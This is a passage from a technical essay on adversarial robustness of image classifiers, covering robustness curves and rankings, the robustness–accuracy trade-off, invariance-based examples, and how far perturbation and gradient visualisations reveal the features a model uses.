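Part of the explanation is that the ten sizes cover the whole range, so models can also change places below 4/255. But besides that pair, at least four others must change order beyond 4/255. The two models in the pair rank first and sixth at that size, with robust accuracies of 53.9% and 45.2%. For the sixth to overtake the first, it must also pass each of the four models between them, unless that model overtakes the first too.

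The paper's text describes the single pair as the only one that changes order *solely* beyond 4/255. On that reading, the two findings are consistent, and every other pair that changes order must do so at least once at a smaller size. A ranking at 4/255 can therefore be a poor guide to robustness against smaller perturbations as well as larger ones.

Some of these moves may mean little, since the top two models at 4/255 scored 53.9% and 53.8% on 1,000 images, a difference of one image.

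### One score for the whole curve

Scionis and colleagues propose the defence optimality index to rank models without choosing a size. For each image, they take the largest minimum perturbation that any model in the pool achieves. These values describe an imaginary model that is as robust on every image as the best real one, and its curve is called the defence frontier. A model's index is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the frontier. Since these areas are means, we can write the index as

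$$\text{index}(f) = \frac{\text{mean of } r_f(x)}{\text{mean of } \max_g r_g(x)},$$

where $g$ ranges over all models in the pool. For models A and B, the largest minimums are 0, 3, 5, 9 and 9, with a mean of 5.2. The index is 3.2/5.2, or 62%, for A and 4.8/5.2, or 92%, for B.

All models in a pool share the same denominator, so the index ranks them by mean minimum perturbation. Adding a more robust model lowers the other models' scores but leaves their order unchanged. The frontier depends only on the models in the pool, so a model that scores 90% may still be far from the best possible robustness.

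The ImageNet model that ranks first at 4/255 ranks fourth on the index, with 75.0%. The model that trails it by one image ranks first on the index, with 83.9%. On CIFAR-10, the model with the highest index (87.7%) ranks third at 8/255. The L-infinity ranking was the same with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image.

The index still involves a choice about sizes, because it weights equal intervals equally. An increase in robust accuracy between 20/255 and 21/255 counts as much as the same increase between 1/255 and 2/255. For someone who cares mainly about invisible changes, the left end of the curve is more useful than the index.

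### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that this loss may be unavoidable, and proved it for an artificial task. Each input has a label $y$ of +1 or −1, one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \ldots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1).$$

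The weak features are independent random numbers with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. Suppose $p$ is 0.95, $d$ is 10,000 and $\eta$ is 0.03. A single weak feature predicts the label only slightly better than chance, but the average of all 10,000 has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01. The sign of that average matches the label about 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift this average from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, which cuts the accuracy of this classifier, the most accurate one without an attack, to about 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time without an attack, about five percentage points less, but no change smaller than 1 can fool it.

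No cleverer classifier can avoid this. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier's clean error rate is at most $a$, its robust accuracy against changes of $2\eta$ or more is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,a.$$

With $p$ = 0.95, robust accuracy can be at most 19 times the clean error rate. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

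To see why, consider the 5% of clean inputs whose strong feature points to the wrong label. A classifier with 99% accuracy can get at most a fifth of them wrong, so it must follow the weak features over the strong one on at least four fifths. Now take an input whose strong feature is correct, and let the attacker reverse its weak features. It becomes indistinguishable from a clean input of the other class with a misleading strong feature. The classifier follows the weak features on at least four fifths of such inputs, so under attack it can be right on at most a fifth of the 95% of inputs with a correct strong feature, which is 19% of all inputs.

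More training data would not remove the conflict between robustness and clean accuracy, because the conflict lies in the task itself. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced clean accuracy when they used the full training sets, but improved it when they trained on few images, especially on MNIST.

The proof depends on $p$ being less than 1. If a robust feature always gave the right label, a classifier could be perfectly accurate and robust. The opinion paper *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (Borji, 2022) cites human vision as proof that accuracy and robustness can coexist. Tsipras and colleagues had already replied that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people don't. They added that even if a perfect classifier exists, current models may still get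 part of their accuracy from fragile features and would lose that part in adversarial training. The theorem shows that a trade-off can occur, but not that every possible classifier of photographs must have one.

Other researchers argue that better definitions and training methods can reduce or remove the trade-off. Results on the RobustBench leaderboard support the weaker claim that the cost can shrink. Bunzel compared the leaderboard's models with standard models in July 2026, when its newest entries dated from 2024:

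| | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Most robust model: clean / robust accuracy | 93.6% / 75.28% | 78.80% / 62.12% |
| Mean of all listed models: clean / robust accuracy | 87.49% / 53.44% | 73.12% / 46.69% |
| Best standard model: clean accuracy | 99.5% | 91.0% |
| Mean clean-accuracy loss against the same architecture | 7.9 points | 8.5 points |

The most robust models are 5.9 and 12.2 points less accurate than the best standard ones, but these gaps also reflect differences in architecture. Comparing models with the same architecture better isolates the effect of adversarial training. That comparison is still imperfect because Bunzel took the standard models' accuracies from published sources with varying training recipes. One adversarially trained ImageNet model scored 0.39 points above its standard counterpart, possibly because their training recipes differed.

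The mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024, though some of this gain may come from better architectures. On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with a standard one, reached about 95.2% clean accuracy, the highest among the listed models. These results show that the loss of clean accuracy that comes with robustness is not fixed, but nobody on the leaderboard has eliminated it in every case.

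### Pixel size and visibility

In all of these comparisons, the model with the larger minimum perturbation counts as better. This is doubtful partly because L-infinity size is a poor measure of how different two pictures look. Moving a black-and-white checkerboard sideways by one pixel can change some values from 0 to 1, the largest possible L-infinity change, but a person may not notice. Borji makes the same point about slight rotations, and adds that a numerically small change can remove an important edge. The norm weights all pixels equally, while people rely more on some parts of a picture than others.

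Borji also objects to the focus on invisible changes. An attacker may have no reason to hide a change if nobody checks the images, and errors caused by visible changes matter just as much. A full robustness curve partly addresses this objection because it includes changes large enough for people to see. But it covers only changes that limit how much each pixel can vary, so it gives little information about robustness to rotation, blur or an object blocking the view.

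Kotyan and Vargas (2019) defend L-infinity against some alternatives in *Adversarial Robustness Assessment*. An L1 or L2 limit restricts the total change, so an attacker can concentrate it in one area and make the object unrecognisable. An L-infinity limit prevents this by restricting every pixel separately. This argument is convincing when the limit is small, but under a larger limit, many moderate pixel changes can together form a new object.

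### Other norms can give other rankings

A model that resists L-infinity perturbations may still be weak against other kinds. Scionis and colleagues computed their index for the 20 CIFAR-10 models under four norms. The model that ranked first for L-infinity was 13th for L0, 14th for L1 and 16th for L2. A model trained on L1 perturbations ranked in the top three for L0, L1 and L2, but 16th for L-infinity.

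Kotyan and Vargas found a similar reversal between two architectures trained on CIFAR-10, a ResNet and a CapsNet, using attacks that needed no gradients. When the attack could change ten pixels by any amount, it fooled the ResNet on 85% of images and the CapsNet on 41%. When it could change every pixel by up to 10/255, it fooled the ResNet on 83% and the CapsNet on 97%. They used only 100 images, but the reversal is large.

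Robustness to one norm sometimes carries over to others. Three of the ten ImageNet models in the study by Scionis and colleagues ranked in the top four for all four norms, although they were trained only on L-infinity perturbations. Risse and colleagues found that adversarial training with a margin penalty gave better L2 robustness when it targeted L-infinity perturbations than when it targeted L2 ones. Transfer varies so much between models that researchers need to measure it for each one.

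### When the true class changes

A more basic problem is that a large enough perturbation changes what the picture shows. Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes people see image $x$ as another class. A perfect classifier's minimum perturbation would equal $\varepsilon^*(x)$. If a model's minimum is larger, the model keeps its original answer for the changed picture and so misclassifies it. A larger minimum is therefore better only up to $\varepsilon^*(x)$.

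*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the extreme example of a classifier that always returns the same class, so no perturbation can change its output. On CIFAR-10 it has 10% clean accuracy and 10% robust accuracy at every perturbation size. The minimum perturbation is infinite for the images it classifies correctly, so the mean is infinite too, and ranking classifiers by mean minimum perturbation would put it first.

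A less obvious example is an MNIST classifier that turns every pixel black or white before classifying the digit. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so nearly all changes smaller than 0.5 have no effect. But two images that people read as a 1 and a 4 can become identical after this step, and the classifier then gives them the same label.

An invariance-based adversarial example is an image changed so that people assign it to a new class but the model's prediction stays the same. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, built such images from 100 MNIST test digits. For each digit, their program searched for a training image of another class that closely matched it after small rotations, shifts and other adjustments. The program then moved the original's pixels towards that image, changing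 no pixel by more than 0.3 or 0.4. The researchers also made some examples by hand in an image editor.

Forty people then labelled a mixture of changed and unchanged digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The program succeeded on 21% of digits at size 0.3 and 37% at 0.4, while the handmade examples succeeded on 88% at 0.4.

Robust models did worse than an ordinary one on digits altered enough that people gave them a new label. At perturbation size 0.3, the ordinary network matched the new human labels on 33% of these images, and a network adversarially trained at that size matched none. These percentages come from a small part of the 100 images, but Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks at increasing sizes, and those trained at larger sizes matched the human labels less often.

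They then tested a model whose developers had proved that it keeps the correct test label on at least 87% of MNIST images under any perturbation of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 examples of that size, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label is still right even after the digit has changed.

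Such a model can still do well on ordinary test images if it relies on features that predict the label in the dataset without defining the class. Training on rotated and shifted digits brought robust models closer to human judgements, but those trained at large perturbation sizes still did worse than the ordinary network.

A better distance measure would help only if it matched human categories, and Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one that matches them perfectly is as hard as solving the classification task. A perfect measure would place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. With one labelled example of each class, we could then classify any new image correctly by finding the nearest example.

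### How far these objections reach

Defenders of the L-infinity measure can reply that the MNIST experiment used perturbations of 0.3 and 0.4, or about 77/255 and 102/255, which are far above the customary limits for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The natural-image examples that Tramèr and colleagues cite also exceed these limits. A change of 16/255 can make an ImageNet cat look like a shower-curtain print, and changes of 25/255 can reliably mislead people about CIFAR-10 images.

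This reply works better for ImageNet than for CIFAR-10, where Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their label even at 8/255. It also doesn't justify averaging over the whole curve, since the mean and the defence optimality index reward robustness at sizes where the true class may have changed. Reporting the curve only up to a size at which people still recognise the original class would avoid much of this problem.

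Jacobsen and colleagues call robustness to norm-limited perturbations a useful benchmark task, as long as nobody treats it as robustness to every kind of error. A very small minimum perturbation is strong evidence of a flaw, because changing each pixel by at most 1/255 should not change a classifier's label from cat to dog. If the minimum is large, the classifier doesn't have this kind of flaw, but it may have others.

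Defenders can also cite evidence that robust models are closer to human vision. Reznik and colleagues describe earlier experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, in which researchers designed images that a robust and a non-robust model would classify differently. People's judgements tended to match the robust model's. In other studies, images designed to control the outputs or internal activity of robust networks also affected human judgements and activity in monkeys' visual cortex.

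Reznik and colleagues then tested how far this similarity goes by using an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet models disagreed, for example one choosing "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people chose between the two classes, and each picture received ten judgements. Each of the four models matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another model. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice about 86% of the time.

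The average for the four models had to be about 50%, because exactly one of the two disagreeing models could match each choice. But no model did clearly better than the others, although their robust accuracy at 4/255 ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%. Another 17 robust models that were not used to create the pictures matched individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants matched one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures were designed to be unusually hard for robust models, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary photographs.

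## What a picture of a perturbation can and cannot show

Researchers display a minimum perturbation as a picture to learn which parts of the image the model uses. How the picture looks depends on the model, but also on the display settings, the norm and the attack.

### Making the picture

We first subtract the original image from the adversarial one. Some of the differences are negative, which a screen can't display, and most are too small to see. So we place zero at mid-grey and multiply every change by an amplification factor $k$:

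$$v_i = 0.5 + k\,\delta_i,$$

with each $v_i$ cut back to between 0 and 1. If $k$ is 20, a change of +4/255 becomes 0.81 and a change of −4/255 becomes 0.19. A pixel whose red and blue values rise by 4/255 while its green value falls by 4/255 therefore appears magenta.

Other displays leave out part of this information. A sign picture shows only the direction of each change, so changes of 4/255 and 0.01/255 look the same. An absolute-value picture shows only the size. Averaging the three colours into one shade of grey can hide a change, since changes of +4/255, −4/255 and 0 average to zero.

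The choice of amplification factor can make two models' perturbations look different even when their patterns are the same. Suppose a standard model's minimum perturbation has size 0.25/255 and a robust model's has size 8/255, with the same pattern of rises and falls. With an amplification factor of $k$ = 15, the robust model's picture ranges from 0.03 to 0.97, almost black to almost white, while the standard model's ranges from 0.485 to 0.515 and looks plain grey. If we instead scale each perturbation separately to fill the range from black to white, the pictures are identical, and a reader can't tell that one perturbation is 32 times as large as the other. A caption should therefore give both the amplification factor and the perturbation size.

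The limits on pixel values can also put a copy of the original image into the picture. A white pixel can only get darker and a black one can only get lighter, so the perturbation of a white object on a black background is a negative of the object, whatever the model has learned. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, demonstrated this with a photograph of a lemon. When they clipped the adversarial images to the legal range, the inverted perturbations had brighter colours and followed the lemon's outline more closely than without clipping, so they left their images unclipped. A minimum perturbation has to stay within the limits, so a safer picture would leave out any pixel whose original value is closer to 0 or 1 than the size of the perturbation.

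### Brightness does not rank importance

If we ignore the limits on pixel values, a linear model's minimum L-infinity perturbation changes every pixel with a non-zero weight by the same amount. A pixel with a weight of 0.5 changes as much as one with a weight of 0.0005, even though its change affects the score a thousand times more. A picture of the perturbation's absolute values is therefore uniform across all pixels with non-zero weights and doesn't show which ones matter more. A picture of its signs shows which direction to move each pixel to lower the score, but not how much each move matters.

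The attack determines how pixels with a weight of zero look, because changing them within the limit doesn't affect the model's output. PGD leaves its random starting values there as speckle, while an attack that starts from the original image may leave those pixels grey. Two pictures for the same model and image can therefore have different backgrounds, and neither background is evidence about the model.

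L-infinity attacks on deep networks change pixels with weak gradients about as much as pixels with strong ones, so both look about equally bright in a picture of the perturbation. Much of the noise in these pictures may come from the pixels with weak gradients.

An L2 perturbation avoids this problem in a linear model, because it changes each pixel in proportion to the pixel's weight. A gradient map, which shows the slope of a score or of the loss at each pixel, avoids it too. Another option is to multiply each change in the L-infinity perturbation by the gradient at that pixel. In the earlier three-pixel model, all the changes had a size of 0.1, but the products have sizes of 0.05, 0.025 and 0.025, which are the amounts each pixel took off the score. In a deep network, the products only approximate each pixel's effect on the score, because the gradient changes on the way to the boundary.

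Gradient maps can mislead. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that a standard classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. For example, adding the same function of the image to every class's score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but each score's gradient now includes the gradient of the added function, which could look like anything. The minimum perturbation stays the same because it depends only on differences between scores. The gradient of the loss also stays the same, so it is safer to map than the gradient of one score.

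### What people see

Perturbations and gradients of standard models usually look like noise. Tsipras and colleagues displayed the loss gradients of standard and adversarially trained networks side by side. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they clipped values to within three standard deviations of the mean and rescaled the result to between 0 and 1. The standard networks' gradients had no visible pattern, while the robust networks' gradients followed edges and other features that people notice. The rescaling removes differences in the gradients' overall size, so the images show only differences in pattern.

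Tsipras and colleagues also used PGD to make much larger changes than those used in training. The L-infinity limits were 0.125 on CIFAR-10 and 0.25 on a version of ImageNet with broad classes such as dog and bird, about 8 and 50 times the training limits. The altered images for the standard networks looked like noisy originals, while those for the robust networks often looked like another class. These images do not show minimum perturbations, and Tsipras and colleagues note that changes of this size can alter the true class.

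Researchers call this property perceptually aligned gradients. The term covers both gradients that highlight features people recognise and gradients that an attack can follow to turn an image into a recognisable example of another class. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) attacked face classifiers to reconstruct people's faces, and found that the more robust classifiers generally gave more recognisable gradients. The gradients of adversarially trained models traced the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face.

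*What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues, 2019) compared standard and robust ImageNet networks using three kinds of sensitivity map: the gradient of the correct class's score, the gradient of the loss, and guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at each layer on the way back to the pixels. The robust networks had been trained on one-step L-infinity perturbations of 0.005, or about 1.3/255. Both plain gradient maps were easier to read for the robust networks than for the standard ones. With guided backpropagation, the standard and robust ResNet-50s both picked out the main object, but the robust one did not respond to fine texture such as a dog's hair or an insect's wing.

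Itazuri and colleagues acknowledged a report that guided backpropagation gives much the same map whatever the model's parameters are, though they could not reproduce this effect. They also tested accuracy on altered images, so their case doesn't depend on the maps alone. Repeated median filtering, which removes weak edges and noise but keeps strong edges, lowered the standard networks' accuracy more, and the robust networks became the more accurate of the two. Gaussian blur, which weakens all edges, lowered the accuracy of both kinds by about the same amount.

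### Averaging perturbations over 270 networks

Menn and colleagues suspected that standard models' perturbations also contain recognisable features, but that noise hides them and each model has learned only some of them. To test this, they took 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes and 270 downloaded networks. For each network, they made ten copies of every photograph, added different faint random noise to each copy, and attacked every copy. They then averaged each photograph's 2,700 perturbations into one. To display the result of an untargeted attack, they multiplied this average by −1 and adjusted its mean and spread to match ordinary ImageNet pictures.

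The average showed a recognisable outline of the photographed object, such as a shark or a frog. The outline is a negative in the perturbation itself, so adding it to the photograph reduces the object's contrast. Groups of twelve people tried to match each averaged picture to one of the 20 classes. For the repeated gradient-sign attack, they chose the original photograph's class 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. VGG-16, a network outside the 270, classified 56.0% of the same attack's averages correctly, but only 5.5% of perturbations from a single ResNet-50.

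The averaged perturbations also worked as attacks. Menn and colleagues set every change in the averaged and single-network perturbations to +0.02 or −0.02, keeping its sign, and tested both kinds on networks that had not produced the single-network ones. Mean accuracy was 81.3% on the original photographs, 63.3% with ResNet-50's perturbations and 13.2% with the averaged perturbations. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

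The outlines still appeared without the added noise, though less clearly, so the noise did not create them. They also appeared with attacks that use no gradients. Targeted attacks gave subtler results. When the target was a similar class, the averaged perturbation added features of that class, such as a larger, redder crest that made a hen look like a cock.

This is good evidence that many networks respond to features people can recognise, but weaker evidence about any one network, because averaging keeps what the 270 networks share and cancels what is peculiar to each. Some of the discarded "noise" may be a pattern that one network uses, so the average is not a reliable description of the features a particular model uses.

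### From resemblance to reliance

In *Secure Diagnostics* (2025), a study of X-ray classifiers, researchers chose models by their robustness, on the view that robust models learn human-relevant features and that their maps focus on bones and fracture lines. The step from "the picture resembles an object part" to "the model relies on that part" requires four premises:

1. The resemblance comes from the model rather than from the display, the pixel limits or the attack.
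2. The model is more sensitive to the pixels that form the resemblance than to other pixels.
3. If the model is sensitive to a part, its accuracy would fall without that part.
4. The model responds to the property that people recognise, such as the outline of an ear, and not to something else in the same pixels, such as fur texture.

The lemon photograph shows how the resemblance can have a source other than the model. An L-infinity perturbation changes pixels by equal amounts, so a raw picture of it gives little evidence of which pixels the classifier is more sensitive to. Gradient maps and L2 perturbations give better evidence of relative sensitivity, but they don't establish which features the classifier relies on.

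An invented example shows this gap. Suppose a model answers "cat" when its score for either ears or whiskers is above 0.5, and a photograph scores 0.9 for ears and 0.8 for whiskers. If the cat score is the larger of the two, its gradient with respect to the whisker score is zero, so a gradient map shows only the ears, even though the whiskers also support the answer. The minimum perturbation must lower both scores to 0.5, so its picture shows both parts. Neither picture shows that the model would still answer "cat" if we completely removed only the ears or only the whiskers.

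Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether pixels with larger gradients matter more. They ranked each image's pixels by gradient size, then trained new networks on two datasets, one keeping only the top-ranked pixels and the other only the bottom-ranked. If large gradients mark useful pixels, the first dataset should give higher accuracy. For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the top-ranked pixels gave lower accuracy whenever the datasets kept less than 40% of the pixels. For adversarially trained networks, the top-ranked pixels were more useful. The comparison is indirect because it measures how much a new network can learn from the pixels, and it assumes that similar architectures learn similar classifiers.

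Their second experiment removes that doubt by using images in which only the digit determines the class. Each BlockMNIST image stacks two blocks in random order, one containing a handwritten 0 or 1 and the other a fixed square pattern. Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the square pattern changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the standard networks' gradients highlighted the pattern as well as the digit, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

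Shah and colleagues attribute the false highlights to "feature leakage", in which a gradient marks places where the digit appears in other images. When they always put the digit on top, the standard networks' gradients stopped highlighting the pattern. They also proved that leakage can occur in an idealised network with one very wide hidden layer. On a simplified version of the task, one solution with the largest possible margin has a gradient that is equally strong at every position where the signal could appear, including those where it is absent.

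These results support using robust models' gradients to locate the features they use, at least on such tasks. They don't establish that the model uses the property people recognise there. A BlockMNIST network could tell 0 from 1 by the hole in the middle or by the width of the digit, and its gradients could highlight the digit in either case. Finding out whether robust models use outlines or textures in photographs requires separate tests.

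A picture's strong resemblance to the object can even be a bad sign. In *Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen (2020) give the example of telling a 3 from a 5. The lower halves of the two digits are similar, so a good explanation should highlight only the upper half, even though a picture of the whole digit would be easier to recognise. They therefore measured the angle between the gradient and the shortest change that turns the image into a real example of the other class, which they estimated with an image generator. Training with PGD brought the gradient closer to that direction, but the most robust model did not always have the best-aligned gradient.

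### Why robust models have readable gradients

Readable gradients appear in robust models built in different ways, which makes them better evidence of what such models have in common than if only one training method produced them. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, studied randomised smoothing, which averages a network's outputs over many noisy copies of the input. They used no adversarial training in their main experiments, but changing an image to raise the smoothed network's score for a class still produced recognisable features of that class. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes similar gradients in 1-Lipschitz networks, whose outputs can't change by more than their inputs do.

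With strong smoothing noise, the attack tended to produce a single example of the target class, while with weak noise it scattered features across the image. Images that Kaur and colleagues generated from random starting points often lacked overall coherence, and one "solar dish" consisted of several overlapping dishes. Recognisable parts therefore do not prove that a model represents a whole object.

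Conversely, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested whether readable gradients make a network robust by training for such gradients directly. They trained only on unperturbed images and added a penalty to the ordinary loss for the angle between the network's gradient for each class and a chosen target direction. One set of targets came from an image generator. Simpler targets pointed from each image to the average picture of a class, or to a single arbitrary picture from that class.

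| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 93.61% | 0% |
| Gradients towards one picture per class | 79.46% | 13.50% |
| Gradients towards the class average | 81.41% | 11.24% |
| Gradients from an image generator | 78.56% | 23.97% |
| L-infinity adversarial training | 82.49% | 37.59% |

The gain in robustness shows that aligning a model's gradients changes more than their appearance. But the experiment also makes resemblance less informative, because researchers can train gradients to point towards an arbitrary frog picture. The resemblance to a frog then comes from their choice of target. Ganz and colleagues judged the alignment by eye.

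Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain readable gradients by what robust models ignore. Natural images fill only a thin, curved surface, called a manifold, in the space of all possible pixel lists. A small step along the surface leads to another plausible picture, while a step off it adds something like static. Split the gradient $g$ into a part along the surface, $g_{\text{on}}$, and a part at right angles to it, $g_{\text{off}}$. If we add faint random noise $u$ with the same variance in every direction, the output changes by about $g \cdot u$, and the share of the mean squared change due to off-surface noise is

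$$\frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|g_{\text{on}}\|^2 + \|g_{\text{off}}\|^2}.$$

If the two parts have lengths 3 and 4, this share is 16/25, or 64%. If training shrinks the off-surface part from 4 to 1, the share falls to 10%, and the gradient points almost entirely along the surface, where changes look like natural pictures. So, at least for small noise, being relatively insensitive to static is the same property as having a gradient that resembles a natural change.

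Robust training should favour this outcome because a model needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell classes apart, but can lose its off-surface sensitivity with little effect on classification. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have not rigorously proved this step. Their CIFAR-10 experiments, which included L2 but not L-infinity adversarial training, are consistent with it. As they increased the robustness penalty, off-surface sensitivity fell first, and the gradients came to resemble those derived from an image generator. With still stronger penalties, on-surface sensitivity, accuracy and this resemblance all fell, so moderately robust models had the most readable gradients.

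On this account, a readable gradient shows that the model has stopped responding to static, but it doesn't show which recognisable parts of the image the model needs. Srinivas and colleagues add that if the background is correlated with the class, even the best possible classifier should respond to the background, and its gradients need not single out the object.

The clean, sparse look of many robust models' maps has a different explanation. A small L-infinity perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ raises the loss by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradients, so L-infinity adversarial training acts as a penalty on that sum. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a version of this for two-layer networks, in a limit where the data and the network grow and the perturbation shrinks. Among equally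 accurate classifiers, training then favours those with small total gradients, balanced against the network's complexity. Such a penalty tends to set many gradients to zero.

Suppose two pixels always carry the same signal, but pixel A varies twice as much as pixel B. A linear model could get a total response of 1 with weights of 0.5 on A and 0 on B, or 0.4 on A and 0.2 on B. The penalty favors the first pair because its absolute sum is smaller (0.5 against 0.6). B then looks black in the map only because it has less contrast than A. A dark background in a robust model's map may therefore mean that the background has low contrast, rather than that the model can tell it from the object.

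Menn and colleagues had proposed nearly the opposite mechanism, in which adversarial training reduces the gradient's L2 norm, removing noise and spreading the weight evenly over related pixels. In the two-pixel example, the L2 norm does favour 0.4 and 0.2. Their argument suits training on L2 perturbations, but the account by Lunk and colleagues better fits L-infinity training.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the main directions of variation in natural images with those among the inputs that a model assigns to a class. In standard models the match was no better than chance, and in the most robust ones it was only slightly better. A model can have readable gradients near a photograph and still accept a great many inputs that look nothing like a photograph.

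### Useful checks

The check that takes the least compute is to rerun the attack from several random starting points and compare the perturbations that come close to the smallest size found. If a pixel's change has the same sign in every run, the model probably determines that sign, whereas the sign for an irrelevant pixel will vary. If every sign were random, about 294 of 150,528 values would still agree across ten runs by chance. A consistent sign also doesn't show that a pixel matters much, since even a tiny gradient can determine it.

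Repeating the attack in L2 helps, because the size of the L2 change at each pixel depends on how sensitive the classifier is to that pixel. If a face stands out in the L2 picture and the L-infinity signs are also stable there, the pattern is unlikely to be an artifact of one norm. If the two pictures highlight different regions, neither is enough on its own to support a claim about the classifier.

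We can also replace the trained weights with random ones and draw the picture again. The network is then no longer trained to recognise dogs, so if the dog's outline remains, it came from the photograph or the method. Shah and colleagues review earlier tests of this kind, in which guided backpropagation and several other popular methods gave nearly the same maps after randomisation, while plain gradients changed as they should. Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, since plain gradients passed it but also highlighted the unused block in BlockMNIST.

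Attacks confined to a region test sensitivity more directly. We find the minimum perturbation when only the object's pixels can change, then repeat for the background. The comparison must account for area, because a larger region looks more sensitive even when every pixel matters equally. In a linear model with equal absolute weights, an attack on an object that fills 40% of the picture needs 2.5 times the whole-image minimum, while an attack on the remaining 60% needs only 1.67 times. Multiplying each minimum by the region's area corrects for this in the linear case. For deep networks, random regions of the same area give a baseline.

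Menn and colleagues did something similar with their averaged perturbations, again with every change set to 0.02. Changing only the object lowered mean accuracy from 81.8% to 32.2–37.0%, depending on the attack. Changing only the background lowered it to 60.6–69.0%, even though the background was larger. But they computed each perturbation for the whole image and then split it, so an attack designed for the background alone might lower accuracy more. They also counted everything inside the object's outline as a human-identifiable feature, so the result concerns location and can't separate shape from texture.

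To test whether a model relies on part of an image, we have to remove that part and measure accuracy. Blanking the unused block worked well in BlockMNIST, but a grey patch on a photograph may cause errors because it is unfamiliar to the model. Shah and colleagues avoided this problem by retraining their networks on the masked images, but this meant they were testing new networks instead of the original ones.

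## Whether perturbations reveal real features of the data

A standard model's perturbation usually looks like static. The static could be an accident of one network's weights and so reveal nothing about photographs of cats, or it could consist of patterns that people can't see but that go with the label "cat" throughout the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued for the second explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* and tested it by training new networks on altered images.

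### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Take two classes with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. They rescale it to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0.$$

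It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after the worst permitted perturbation of every image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

A useful, non-robust feature correlates with the label on ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse the correlation.

The artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, described earlier, has one feature of each kind. The strong feature matches the label 95% of the time, so its correlation with the label is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. The average of the 10,000 weak features, rescaled to variance 1, has a correlation of 0.95. If an attacker can shift every input by 0.06, the first correlation falls to 0.84 and the second to −0.95. Ordinary training uses only the correlations before the attack, and by that standard the fragile feature is better.

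Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls this definition vacuous because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all real images. For example, we could take a robust measure of furriness and add a quantity that is zero for every natural photograph but changes sharply when pixel values change slightly. The sum is useful and non-robust, but the added quantity predicts nothing. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definitions allow such combinations, and rely on their experiments to rule them out.

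### Training on robust features alone

The first experiment used a training set that contained mainly robust features. Ilyas and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of L2 size up to 0.5. For each training image $x$, they picked another training image at random and changed its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps to solve

$$\min_{x_r} \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2,$$

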